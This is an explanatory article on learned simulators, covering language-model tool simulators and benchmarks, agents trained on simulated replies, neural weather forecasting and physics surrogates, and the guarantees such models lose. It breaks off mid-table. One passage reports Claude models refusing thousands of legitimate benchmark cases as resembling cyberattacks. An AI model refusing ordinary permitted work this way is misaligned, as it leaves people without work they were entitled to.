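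One of the calls comes from a phone login system, where a tool called `verify_otp` checks the one-time code a user types in. When the code is right, the tool sends a reply and changes five stored fields. The table shows which of these each model predicted correctly.

| | DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM-5 | Qwen3.5 | MiniMax | Claude | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the agent | right | right | right | right | wrong |
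| User marked as verified | wrong | right | right | right | wrong |
| Time of verification | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Attempt record | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Code marked as used | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| Session record | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Six of the seven models returned the right reply, but none got the whole state right. Qwen3.5 came closest. Its only error was the time, which was off by 34 seconds, and no model could have determined the exact value. That error would probably do no harm in a simulator.

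The error in the first column is serious. DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM-5 predicted the correct reply and marked the code as used, but left the user unverified. If the agent then tries to change the account's password, which the simulated system allows only for verified users, the system refuses. The agent can't enter the code again because it has already been used, and nothing in the earlier reply suggests that anything went wrong. As with the missing 30 in the two-account bank, a test inside this simulator would count the simulator's mistake as the agent's failure.

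Training a model to predict changes to stored data helps somewhat. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on 6,230 examples of calls and the changes they cause, taken from environments not used in the test. It got 27% of the changed states right, compared with 23% for the best large model without reasoning. When there were exactly five changes, it got only 2% right. Meta's CWM applies a related idea to code in general. This neural model learned from program traces, which are step-by-step records of the values a program holds while it runs.

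### Long histories and objects that no command names

*EnvSimBench* supplies the correct state before every call, so the model doesn't have to track it. In normal use, a simulator has to reconstruct the state from the session so far. *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tests this harder task on 1,632 cases from coding, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. Each case gives the model a history and a final action, and the model must predict what the environment returns. Saban and colleagues ran every final action in real software to get the reference output. Fixed rules settle the clear matches and mismatches, and a language model judges the rest, such as predictions that describe the right game outcome in different words.

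OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first of 20 models with 49.57%, compared with 28.13% for Grok 4.6. 631 of the cases were not solved by any model, and only 4 were solved by all 20.

The models succeeded less often when an action's effects spread further. Their average success rate was 43.5% when the action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only objects named in the action, and 5.1% when it also changed other objects, as when closing a customer's account cancels the payments scheduled from it. GPT-6 Astra solved 34.3% of these last cases, and the next best model solved 8.4%.

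Unnamed objects alone don't explain the 5.1%. Almost all the cases of this kind are artificial audits, in which the final action is a request for a long report on a history that often runs to hundreds of steps, and one wrong value in the report makes the whole answer count as wrong. Length of history, size of output and spread of effects therefore rise together. When Saban and colleagues compared short and long histories built from the same template, the long ones were no longer at a disadvantage, though that comparison covers few of the longest cases.

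One of the audits shows how the models go wrong. In the audited system, sponsors vote on requests, and formulas given at the start determine each vote's weight from a hidden number. Over 720 steps, actions set or change this number 49 times, and the history never displays it. GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct value, 89, and approved the first request. Grok 4.6 tracked the state incorrectly and arrived at 262. It then applied every formula correctly to that number and denied the request.

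In a shorter example, from a game that limits crafting, Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the player would craft one more charge for a banana. The real game did not allow this because the player had used up a quota set eleven steps earlier. Anyone reading only the last command and the predicted reply would miss the error.

Refusals distort the ranking. Four Claude models refused to answer 3,696 times in total, nearly always because of safeguards that block requests resembling cyberattacks, and Saban and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 675 of the 1,632 cases and still came third, with a success rate of 26.35%. It succeeded on about 45% of the cases it didn't refuse, but that figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 49.57%, since the remaining cases may be easier or harder than average. Counting refusals as failures makes sense when choosing a simulator,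 because the agent gets no reply, but they are missing data when measuring how well a model can track software.

Saban and colleagues work at Patronus AI, which develops simulators for training agents. They included the company's own Digital World Model in their test, and it came nineteenth, with 5.21%. The smaller version of *Qwen-AgentWorld* came fifteenth, with 14.46%. On the Qwen Team's own benchmark, AgentWorldBench, it had scored within two points of GPT-5.4, whose successor, GPT-5.5, reached 25.18% on Saban and colleagues' test. AgentWorldBench averages five grades for each reply, while Saban and colleagues require the whole answer to be correct.

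### Agents trained on simulated replies

In several experiments, simulated environments improved agents' performance in the real environment despite such error rates.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) first checked whether plans that work in a simulator also work in reality. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on tens of thousands of sessions from each of four text environments, including ALFWorld (household chores), TextWorld (an adventure game) and WebShop (an imitation online shop). Seven agents then attempted tasks inside the simulator, and Li and colleagues replayed the agents' actions, step by step, in the original program.

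| Environment | Next reply exactly right | Success when acting in the real environment | Success inside the simulator | Success when replayed in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| ScienceWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

The success rates are averages over the seven agents. In the household and science environments, where the simulator received a full description of the starting state, plans made in simulation worked almost as often as plans made in the real program. WebShop was harder because the simulator had to invent search results. The replayed plans of one agent, GPT-4o, succeeded 56% as often as its plans in the real shop. When Li and colleagues started the simulator from real search results instead, GPT-4o's replayed plans succeeded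 nearly as often as its plans in the real shop.

Averages can hide false successes. In TextWorld, the weakest agent, GPT-4o-mini, completed every task in the simulator, but only 69% of those action sequences worked in the real game. The agent had not yet learned anything from the simulator, so it was not deliberately gaming it. The simulator had been trained on sessions by GPT-4o, a stronger agent, and was less reliable when an agent took unusual steps. In ScienceWorld, adding sessions from several other agents to the training data raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on replayed action sequences from 49% to 81% of its real success rate.

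Li and colleagues also used simulated sessions as training material. An agent trained on 1,000 successful simulated sessions of ScienceWorld did as well in the real game as one trained on 1,000 real sessions, and an agent trained on both sets did better than either. In WebShop, a simulator also helped without further training. Checking out ends the session, so a wrong purchase is final. They let agents simulate the checkout first and buy only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two such checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, although most agents gained only a few percentage points.

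*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports experiments on more realistic work. The Qwen Team used the larger version of the simulator to train smaller agents by reinforcement learning, then tested them on tasks with real tools. Claw-Eval and QwenClawBench test everyday office work such as sorting email and managing files. Tool Decathlon and MCPMark require many calls to software such as databases and GitHub, and WideSearch requires collecting facts from the web into a table. In some training runs, written instructions specified how the simulator should behave at each step, for example by returning an error or withholding part of a result.

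| Test | Before | After simulated training | After simulated training with step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | 65.4 | 69.7 | – |
| QwenClawBench | 47.9 | 55.0 | – |
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| WideSearch | 34.0 | – | 50.3 |

The quality of the simulator mattered. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model without simulator training, replaced the simulator for the office tasks, one score rose by 1.3 points and the other stayed flat.

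The instructions mattered even more. Besides making the tasks difficult, those for the tool tasks came with a summary of the hidden state, such as the contents of the database and who had permission to change it, and the final condition for success. The Qwen Team had extracted all this from sessions with real tools. For the search tasks, it built 1,000 fictional worlds, each around a database of 300 to 500 rows. The language model wrote the search results, but a conventional program stored the facts and found the correct answers with ordinary database queries. The successful runs thus spared the simulator much of the work that *EnvSimBench* and Saban and colleagues found it does badly. Without such help, the agent's score on Tool Decathlon fell slightly. The Qwen Team attributes this to the simulator having too little information to give faithful replies.

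In one comparison, an agent that practised searching in the fictional worlds outperformed one that practised with a live search engine, reaching 50.3 on WideSearch against 45.6 over the first 60 training steps. The simulator had instructions to show only fragments that hinted at each page's contents, so its agent learned to open pages and read them, going from 2.5 to 4 page readings per task. The agent with the live engine often found enough in the summaries, and its page readings fell to 1.5. This is good evidence that the fictional worlds taught a useful habit. It is weaker evidence that the simulator was accurate, because a live search engine with shorter summaries might have taught the same habit.

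Learning to predict an environment's replies can also improve an agent directly, without a simulator. The Qwen Team trained a model only to predict these replies, one at a time, and then used it as an agent. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks, rose from 33.3 to 39.6, and it also improved on six other tests. When the model's reasoning included a prediction of what a command would do, the prediction was right 78% of the time, up from 70%. One task was to set up a mailing list on a mail server that kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the model predicted that the server would choose a delivery route before checking the recipient, so it kept changing the routes until time ran out. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server checks the recipient first, added the address to the list of known recipients, and completed the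 task.

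## Learned emulators of weather and physical equations

Learned simulators are most advanced in weather forecasting. Public agencies now issue forecasts from neural networks every day, and new measurements soon show each forecast's error. Researchers call such a network an *emulator*, a learned simulator that reproduces a physical system or the output of existing scientific code.

### What a numerical weather model computes

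A hand-written weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each. It calculates how fast each value is changing from equations for the motion of air, heat and water, uses these rates to advance every box by a short time step, then repeats. Many thunderclouds are smaller than a box, so programmers add simplified formulas, called parameterisations, for the clouds' average effect.

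Physics-based weather models have to take short time steps. In Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), the German model ICON took steps of 4.5 seconds on a 2.5-kilometre grid and 144 seconds on an 80-kilometre grid. A ten-day forecast on the finer grid would take 192,000 steps. HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), is the usual standard of comparison and needs about an hour on a supercomputer for a ten-day forecast.

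### How GraphCast steps the atmosphere forward

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) forecast the same ten days in 40 six-hour steps, in under a minute on a single AI chip. It describes each state of the atmosphere with 227 values at each of 1,038,240 points, which are about 28 kilometres apart at the equator. That is roughly 236 million numbers per state. The model takes as input the current state and the one from six hours earlier.

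An encoder condenses the grid into 40,962 nodes spread evenly over the globe. In each of 16 rounds, every node updates its contents using those of the nodes it is linked to. Some links are short and others span long distances, so information about a distant storm can arrive quickly. A decoder then converts the nodes into changes in the grid values, which are added to the current state. The result becomes an input to the next step.

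Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast to minimise squared error on weather from 1979 to 2017. They began with single-step forecasts and gradually extended them to 12 steps, or three days, so the network also learned to forecast from its own predictions. On later weather, GraphCast beat HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length.

GraphCast's training data came from ERA5, a *reanalysis*. To produce a reanalysis, software runs a hand-written weather model through past decades and repeatedly adjusts its state to fit the measurements. The model fills in the places and altitudes that nobody measured, so some of what GraphCast learned is the older model's estimate. When a forecast is checked against a reference that covers the whole grid, that reference is also partly a model's output. Lam and colleagues left rainfall out of their comparison because ERA5's rainfall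 has known biases.

### Learned forecasts in daily use

ECMWF put its learned model, AIFS Single, into operation on February 25, 2025, and added AIFS-ENS, a version that produces many possible forecasts, in July. It upgraded both in 2026. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, lists additions including ocean waves, more land-surface variables and more levels in the stratosphere. The new AIFS Single forecasts waves several days ahead substantially better than the latest version of IFS, ECMWF's physical model. ECMWF also reports better snow-cover forecasts.

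AIFS still depends on IFS, which produces the estimate of the current atmosphere that every AIFS forecast starts from. ECMWF also trains AIFS-ENS on several years of these estimates, after first training it on ERA5. A change to IFS therefore changes the input to AIFS. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the scores of AIFS-ENS fell in some areas with the 2026 upgrade of IFS, most of all in the Arctic. Adding data from a prototype of the new IFS to the training partly restored the scores. When compared with observations of Arctic temperature, AIFS-ENS still generally outperformed IFS.

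The strongest recent evidence on dangerous weather concerns tropical cyclones. Forecasters don't know the exact current state of the atmosphere, so they run an *ensemble* of many forecasts, whose spread shows how uncertain the outcome is. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared ensembles from three learned models with IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physical ensemble, on 178 cyclones. For each storm, they took about 50 runs of 15 days, turned the predicted positions into a probability map, and scored the map by its probability density at the storm's observed position. The table covers the 147 storms that appeared in enough runs.

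| Learned model | Seasons | Storms scored | Better than IFS-ENS on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 2021–2023 | 106 | 58% |
| GenCast | 2021–2023 | 106 | 68% |
| GenCast, operational version | 2025 | 41 | 78% |
| FGN | 2025 | 41 | about 90% |

For a typical 2025 storm, Google DeepMind's FGN assigned about two and a half times as much probability density to the observed position as IFS-ENS did. FGN also located the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately, but it underestimated the wind speeds, while IFS-ENS kept its average error in peak wind below 10%. An evacuation planner would therefore get more accurate locations from FGN but more accurate wind speeds from IFS-ENS. ERA5 itself underestimates cyclone winds, and Chalumeau and colleagues found that the 2025 models' storm intensities stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on newer ECMWF data.

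### Why squared error blurs a forecast

Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit town A or town B. The town it hits will have winds of 40 metres per second, and the other will have winds of 10. A forecast that picks one town is exactly right half the time and off by 30 in both towns the other half, so its average squared error is 450 per town. A forecast of 25 for both towns is always off by 15, so its squared error is only 225 per town. Training on squared error therefore favours a forecast of moderate winds in both towns, which can't happen.

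Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues argue in *On the effective resolution of deterministic AI weather models* that an ideally trained deterministic model predicts the average of all possible outcomes, in which whatever is unpredictable cancels out. Most of the learned models that Selz and Craig examined had grid points about 28 kilometres apart, but their winds were roughly as smooth as ICON's on an 80-kilometre grid. Lam and colleagues tested whether GraphCast owed its high scores to blurring by applying the best possible blur to both its forecasts and those of the model it was compared with. GraphCast still scored better in 88.0% of the comparisons.

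Newer models generate an ensemble of sharp forecasts. Many of them train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for an ensemble X and an outcome y is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the ensemble, E is the average, and lower is better. If the storm hits town A and half the ensemble predicted 40 there and half 10, the score is 15 − 7.5 = 7.5. An ensemble that always predicts 25 scores 15. Blurring no longer pays.

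Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues found in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) that this repair is incomplete. In the real atmosphere, energy passes on balance from small swirls of air to larger ones. Forecasts from AIFS-ENS, GenCast and FourCastNet 3 had realistic amounts of energy at each swirl size, so they were no longer too smooth, but they didn't reproduce this transfer. The test covered five-day forecasts from a single starting date.

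### A disturbance a thousand times smaller than usual

Small errors in the starting state of a weather forecast grow, and very small ones grow fastest, mainly in thunderstorms. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it limits how far ahead anyone could predict the weather, even with nearly perfect measurements. Ordinary forecast scores can't be used to tell whether a model reproduces this effect, because the starting errors in real forecasts are too large.

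Selz and Craig first tested this in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), with Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei. They started five forecasts from June 26, 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America, and shrank the usual differences between the starting states to a thousandth. They then measured how far the winds in the five forecasts drifted apart, using

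DKE = var(u) + var(v)

where u and v are the eastward and northward winds and the variance is taken across the forecasts. In ICON's most detailed version, this quantity grew about 100,000-fold within 12 hours. In Pangu-Weather it grew slowly from the start, at the rate typical of large errors. With disturbances of normal size, the two models broadly agreed.

The 2026 study repeated the test on six learned models. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast growth. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some, but it was spread over the map and did not follow the rain as it does in ICON. The cause was mostly rounding errors on graphics chips. When Selz and Craig ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared.

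Selz and Craig also varied the size of the disturbance. In ICON, the gains from reducing it shrank, and predictability levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In Pangu-Weather, each reduction extended the forecast by the same amount, which would imply that perfect measurements could extend it indefinitely. A scientist who used Pangu-Weather to study the limits of forecasting would therefore get the wrong answer. Selz and Craig see no sign of harm to everyday forecasts, whose starting errors are a thousand times larger than the disturbances in the test, though they say rare weather patterns could be an exception.

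Researchers disagree about the cause. Selz and Craig blame the training data, because reanalyses differ from the true atmosphere by far more than the size of the tiny disturbances. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues also blame the data in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), but for leaving out small and fast processes. They used an artificial system of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, for which perfect data exist. They trained forecasting networks of the same design on six selections from those data, which differed in whether they included the fast variables and in the time between steps. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but lacked the butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at the solver's own time step showed rapid growth of small disturbances, much like the real effect, but their forecasts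 were about seven times worse.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues then ran the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. They counted a forecast as skilful as long as its departures from normal weather correlated with the real ones at 0.6 or higher. The 24-hour version was skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for 2.0 days, but only the 1-hour version showed error growth resembling the butterfly effect. This comparison is less clean than the one with artificial equations, because the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, each adding some error, and it produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. Still, both experiments suggest that learned models forecast well partly because they skip the processes through which errors grow fastest. If so, making them more faithful to physics could make their forecasts worse.

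### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a model trained only on weaker storms can forecast the strongest. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre, so the researchers removed from the training data every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This excluded roughly Categories 3 to 5 on the five-step hurricane scale. They trained FourCastNet on this reduced set, on the full set, and on a set that kept the strong storms but lost equally many moments at random. Two further sets lacked strong storms in just one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each set and tested all 25 on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023.

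The networks trained on data that included strong storms forecast the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Lee in 2023 about a day late. In almost all of their runs, the storm's pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, the threshold for Category 5 in these data. The networks trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would then stay above 980. These networks did about as well as the others on ordinary global weather and storm paths, so a forecaster could not have seen this weakness in their usual scores.

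The networks whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean did much better in that ocean, so they had transferred what they learned from the other ocean. Deep lows outside the tropics, which remained in all the training sets, did not help. A different mechanism drives them, and their winds relate to pressure differently.

Sun and colleagues also checked a physical law. Away from the ground, the slope of a surface of equal pressure around a cyclone must balance the forces on the circling wind:

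g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of the pressure surface, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 20 degrees north, a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the centre requires the surface to rise outward by about 5 metres per kilometre. The storms in ERA5 satisfied this balance, but the forecasts did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre, including those from networks trained on the full data. A forecast can therefore put a storm in the right place but give it winds and pressures that are physically inconsistent with each other.

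Tests on real weather records give a similar result to the artificial removal of storms from the data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 where a grid point broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can account for many neighbouring points. Across all weather, GraphCast and Fuxi beat the physics-based model HRES on temperature at most forecast lengths, and they and Pangu-Weather beat it on wind. On the records, HRES beat all three in almost every comparison. The learned models' errors grew nearly in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit. Choosing cases by what happened can favour a model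 that predicts extremes too often, so Zhang and colleagues also chose cases by what the models forecast, and HRES still performed better.

These studies tested older models that give a single forecast. The 2025 cyclone results come from newer ensembles, whose advantage over IFS-ENS was larger near the storms than over the whole globe. But those ensembles had trained on decades of strong cyclones, so their success doesn't show that they can forecast a storm stronger than any before. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports a similar weakness in forecasting storm paths. Pangu-Weather tracked typhoons better overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

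*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a newer, contrasting result. Its network, StormGen, generates plausible rainstorms. After training without the longest and most intense storms, it still generated many in that range. This task is easier than the one Sun and colleagues set, because StormGen only has to produce storms that could happen, while a forecaster has to predict whether an approaching storm will become that extreme.

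KIT (2026), the German institute where Zhang works, lists adding simulated extremes to the training data as one possible remedy. These extremes would have to come from a model that can already produce them. KIT also suggests combining learned models with physical ones.

### NeuralGCM keeps a physical core

NeuralGCM combines a conventional solver with a neural network. At each step, the solver computes the large-scale flow of air from the equations of motion, including gravity and the Earth's rotation. The network supplies the effects of clouds, rain, radiation and other processes too small for the grid, which hand-written models approximate with formulas called parameterisations. These formulas are a major source of error in conventional models, so they are a sensible part to replace.

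The network trains together with the solver on forecasts of up to five days, so it learns how its corrections affect the flow several steps later and can also compensate for the solver's own errors. But as with a purely learned model, the training rewards agreement with ERA5 and doesn't require each correction to represent clouds realistically.

NeuralGCM's physical core helped in one of the tests above but not in the other. Its ensemble version was the only learned model in Chen and colleagues' comparison that passed energy from small to large scales as expected, although it had too little energy at scales of a few hundred kilometres. In Selz and Craig's test, it failed to reproduce the butterfly effect. They point out that the fast growth of small errors starts in thunderstorms, which NeuralGCM learns from ERA5. Smaller changes can also help. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather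 forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports substantially better rainfall forecasts after ECMWF added layers that keep certain outputs within physical bounds.

### Differential equations and the finer grid

The equations in a weather model are partial differential equations, which relate a quantity's change over time to its variation in space. A simpler example describes heat in a metal rod:

∂u/∂t = κ ∂²u/∂x²

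Here u is the temperature, x the position along the rod and κ how well the rod conducts heat. A solver stores the temperature only at points a distance h apart, so it has to estimate the right-hand side from neighbouring values:

∂²u/∂x² ≈ [u(x + h) − 2u(x) + u(x − h)] / h²

If u = x⁴, the exact value at x = 1 is 12, and the estimate improves as the grid gets finer.

| Spacing h | Estimate | Error |
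|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 12.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 12.005 | 0.005 |

Halving the spacing divides the error by four. If the time step is short enough, the error in the computed temperatures shrinks towards zero in the same way. This property is called *convergence*, and engineers can use it to estimate the error without knowing the exact solution. The last two estimates differ by 0.015, and since the error falls fourfold each time, the latest estimate must still be off by about a third of that difference, or 0.005.

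A *neural surrogate* learns the solver's results from examples. Engineers run the solver from many starting conditions and train a network to go from each one directly to the solution at a later time. The network is fast because it can skip thousands of small steps. Its error depends on the examples, the size of the network and how well it was trained, and none of these improves when h gets smaller. If a surrogate's temperatures are wrong by 1%, a grid twice as fine will show the same wrong temperatures at more points. More training data usually help on similar problems, but the user has no rule like the factor of four for estimating the remaining error. The examples also contain the solver's own error.

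Pangu-Weather's time steps are a rough parallel. Shorter steps make a conventional solver's calculations more accurate, but Pangu-Weather's 1-hour version made far worse forecasts than its 24-hour version. This comparison isn't a strict test of convergence, because the versions are separately trained networks.

### Faster than which solver?

The main reason to give up convergence is speed. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined published claims of speed by searching for every article that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a standard method. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, and 60 of those 76 (79%) used an unfair comparison.

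McGreivy and Hakim apply two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because any solver runs faster on a coarser grid. In a two-dimensional simulation, doubling both the grid spacing and the time step cuts the work to an eighth, and doing this three times cuts it to 1/512. A network that is 500 times faster than the fine simulation but only as accurate as the coarse one therefore has no advantage over the coarse one. The second rule is to compare with an efficient method for the problem at hand. For one equation describing a pattern carried along by a current, an article had reported that a network was 24 times faster than a solver with 100 grid points. McGreivy and Hakim used a better method that needed only 13 cells and outperformed the network.

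McGreivy and Hakim reran ten results in this way. In nine cases the stronger solver was at least 100 times faster than the original, and in seven it outperformed the network. Most of these were highly cited results on simple shapes in one or two dimensions, where standard solvers are especially good, so they may win less often on complicated geometries. On the other hand, when McGreivy and Hakim were unsure whether an article had followed a rule, they assumed that it had. The articles they judged fair report smaller speedups, such as 2, 4.1 or 4 to 5 times. They also suspect that many failures go unpublished, since only 4 of the 82 articles reported that machine learning did worse.

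GraphCast's comparison with HRES avoids the main fault. GraphCast was already more accurate on most scores, so running HRES on a coarser grid to save time would not have let it match GraphCast. However, GraphCast's one-minute running time excludes four weeks of training on 32 chips and the computation needed to produce ERA5.

In several of the fair comparisons, a network helps a standard solver reach its answer in fewer iterations. The solver can keep iterating until its equations balance to within a chosen tolerance, so poor output from the network slows the solver but need not make the answer less accurate.

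## What a program guarantees and a learned model does not

A guarantee about a simulator covers every run, including runs nobody has tried, whereas a test result covers only the runs in the test. It can be established without trying every run. For example, if an iterative solver returns an answer only when its equations balance to within a set tolerance, its user knows that every answer it returns meets that tolerance.

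Six guarantees may be lost when a learned simulator replaces a program: results are reproducible, invariants hold at every step, users can look up the state, each output can be traced to a rule, the program explicitly rejects invalid input, and fixing one rule doesn't change the others. Programs don't provide all of these automatically, and some are much easier than others to recover in a learned simulator.

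### Eight capabilities and 200 works

Wang and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on what learned simulators offer. They searched four databases up to June 30, 2026, followed citations from there, and judged the resulting 200 works against eight capabilities that physics engines, game engines and reinforcement-learning environments already have. For each work, they recorded the one to three capabilities it mainly contributes to.

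| Capability | What a hand-written simulator offers | Works mainly contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Asset construction | Maps and objects that a user can change one by one | 38 |
| Physics engine | Motion from numerical solvers, with conserved energy and momentum | 34 |
| Interaction | Agents can act on any element at any moment | 80 |
| Controllability | Exact settings through numerical parameters | 125 |
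| Stability | The same inputs reproduce the same run | 80 |
| State feedback | Structured data on objects, sensors and rewards | 45 |
| Diversity | Controlled variation of scenes | 46 |
| Evaluation metrics | Established measures and true labels | 51 |

Wang and colleagues point out that these counts measure research attention, not success, yet in their overview they label controllability, interaction and stability as strengths because many works address them. That doesn't follow, since many people may work on stability because it is unsolved. Wang and colleagues themselves call drift over long rollouts the main engineering obstacle to practical use. The counts also leave out Genie 2 and Genie 3, which Google DeepMind released without formal papers.

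The survey's separate audit of interfaces is firmer evidence. Wang and colleagues checked whether each of the 163 working models returns particular kinds of information, and they recorded unclear cases separately from those where the information was absent.

### Samplers and solvers

Wang and colleagues trace the models' hallucinations to one root. Current world models, they write, are "conditional-distribution samplers rather than physical-evolution solvers".

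If a ball is dropped from 5 metres, a solver uses the height h and gravity g to calculate that it lands after √(2h/g), or 1.01 seconds. A video model trained on clips of falling balls samples a continuation that resembles those clips, without calculating the landing time from h and g. The ball might land after 0.9 seconds in one run and 1.1 in the next, and both clips could look right.

Hand-written programs can also draw random samples, so sampling is not itself a fault, and some learned models, such as GraphCast, produce a single forecast without sampling. The important difference is where the probabilities come from. In a hand-written dice game, the programmer sets the probability of each face to 1/6, and anyone can check that number. A network learns its probabilities from patterns in its training data, without anyone writing them down.

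The survey goes further, claiming that these models learn visual patterns instead of physical laws. It cites *What-If World*, a test with 319 pairs of prompts, each pair differing in one physical variable. None of the nine models tested scored above 52%. Scores were 14.2% for subtle changes, such as a different mass, and 40.4% for obvious ones, such as a different colour or size. These results fit the claim, but Wang and colleagues caution that how visible a change is may distort such tests. Low scores for nine models are also not enough to conclude that no network could learn a physical law.

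### Repeatable results

A simulator is repeatable if the same starting state, actions and random seed always produce the same run. (The seed is the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices.) *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) explains that driving tests need repeatability because engineers struggle to debug a failure they can't reproduce.

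A program is repeatable when the computer executes the same instructions in the same order. A network with fixed weights and a fixed seed may still give different outputs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls only the random draw, and the probabilities themselves can vary slightly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6.

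A server that processes several users' requests together may add numbers in an order that depends on how many requests there are. The order can affect rounding, and if two possible tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that the same prompt can therefore produce different text alone and in a batch, even when the model always picks the most likely token.

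Engineers can make a model's output repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the number of requests no longer affects the order of additions, and got identical output in 1,000 runs of a small language model. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the first version reduced the system's throughput by about 61.5%. Another method, LLM-42, saves computation by enforcing repeatability only for requests that need it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on the Thinking Machines work in SGLang, a program for running language models.

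Hand-written simulators often aren't repeatable either. Chance and colleagues ran the same scenes many times in CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine. Under some conditions, cars or pedestrians strayed up to 59 centimetres from their average path. The researchers would accept only 1 centimetre, and CARLA met that limit only when the computer ran at 75% of capacity or less and each run ended at the first vehicle collision. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of CARLA scenarios were potentially flaky, meaning the same test may pass once and fail the next. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes in a robot simulation, including event scheduling and image-processing delays.

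Repeatability is therefore a matter of engineering for both kinds of simulator, and it is separate from accuracy. With fixed weights, a fixed seed and a fixed order of additions, the learned bank would give the same wrong balance for Account B, 50, on every run, so its developers could at least reproduce the mistake. Wang and colleagues found little comparable evidence on seeds or repeated runs in their corpus. Without that evidence, a developer comparing two versions of a model can't tell an improvement from chance variation.

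### Invariants at every step

An invariant holds throughout a run if it is true of the starting state and if, whenever it is true of a state s, it is also true of T(s, a) for every valid action a. The total in the two-account bank meets both conditions, since every transfer subtracts an amount from one account and adds the same amount to the other.

Training a network to a low average error gives no such proof. Developers can add a penalty for breaking a known law, or guide training with information about geometry and motion. Wang and colleagues call these soft constraints and give the example of GEM-4D, a video model whose training includes data on where each point in a scene should move next. A real robot's success rate rose from 61% to 81% with this method. Still, soft constraints make violations rarer but do not rule them out.

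A hard constraint builds the law into the simulator's structure. In OrbiSim, an explicit physics module computes the positions and velocities of objects, and a diffusion model only draws the result. MaaG's stored score works the same way. A network trained only to imitate data inherently loses invariants, but developers can preserve any invariant they can write down and build in. Many open-ended scenes, however, have no list of rules to build in.

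### State that a user can query

State is queryable if a user can ask for a named quantity during a run and get the value that the next step will use. The hand-written bank program's state is queryable because the variable a user reads as B's balance is the one the next transfer changes.

The audit shows how rare this is in learned simulators:

| What the model provides | Yes | No | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
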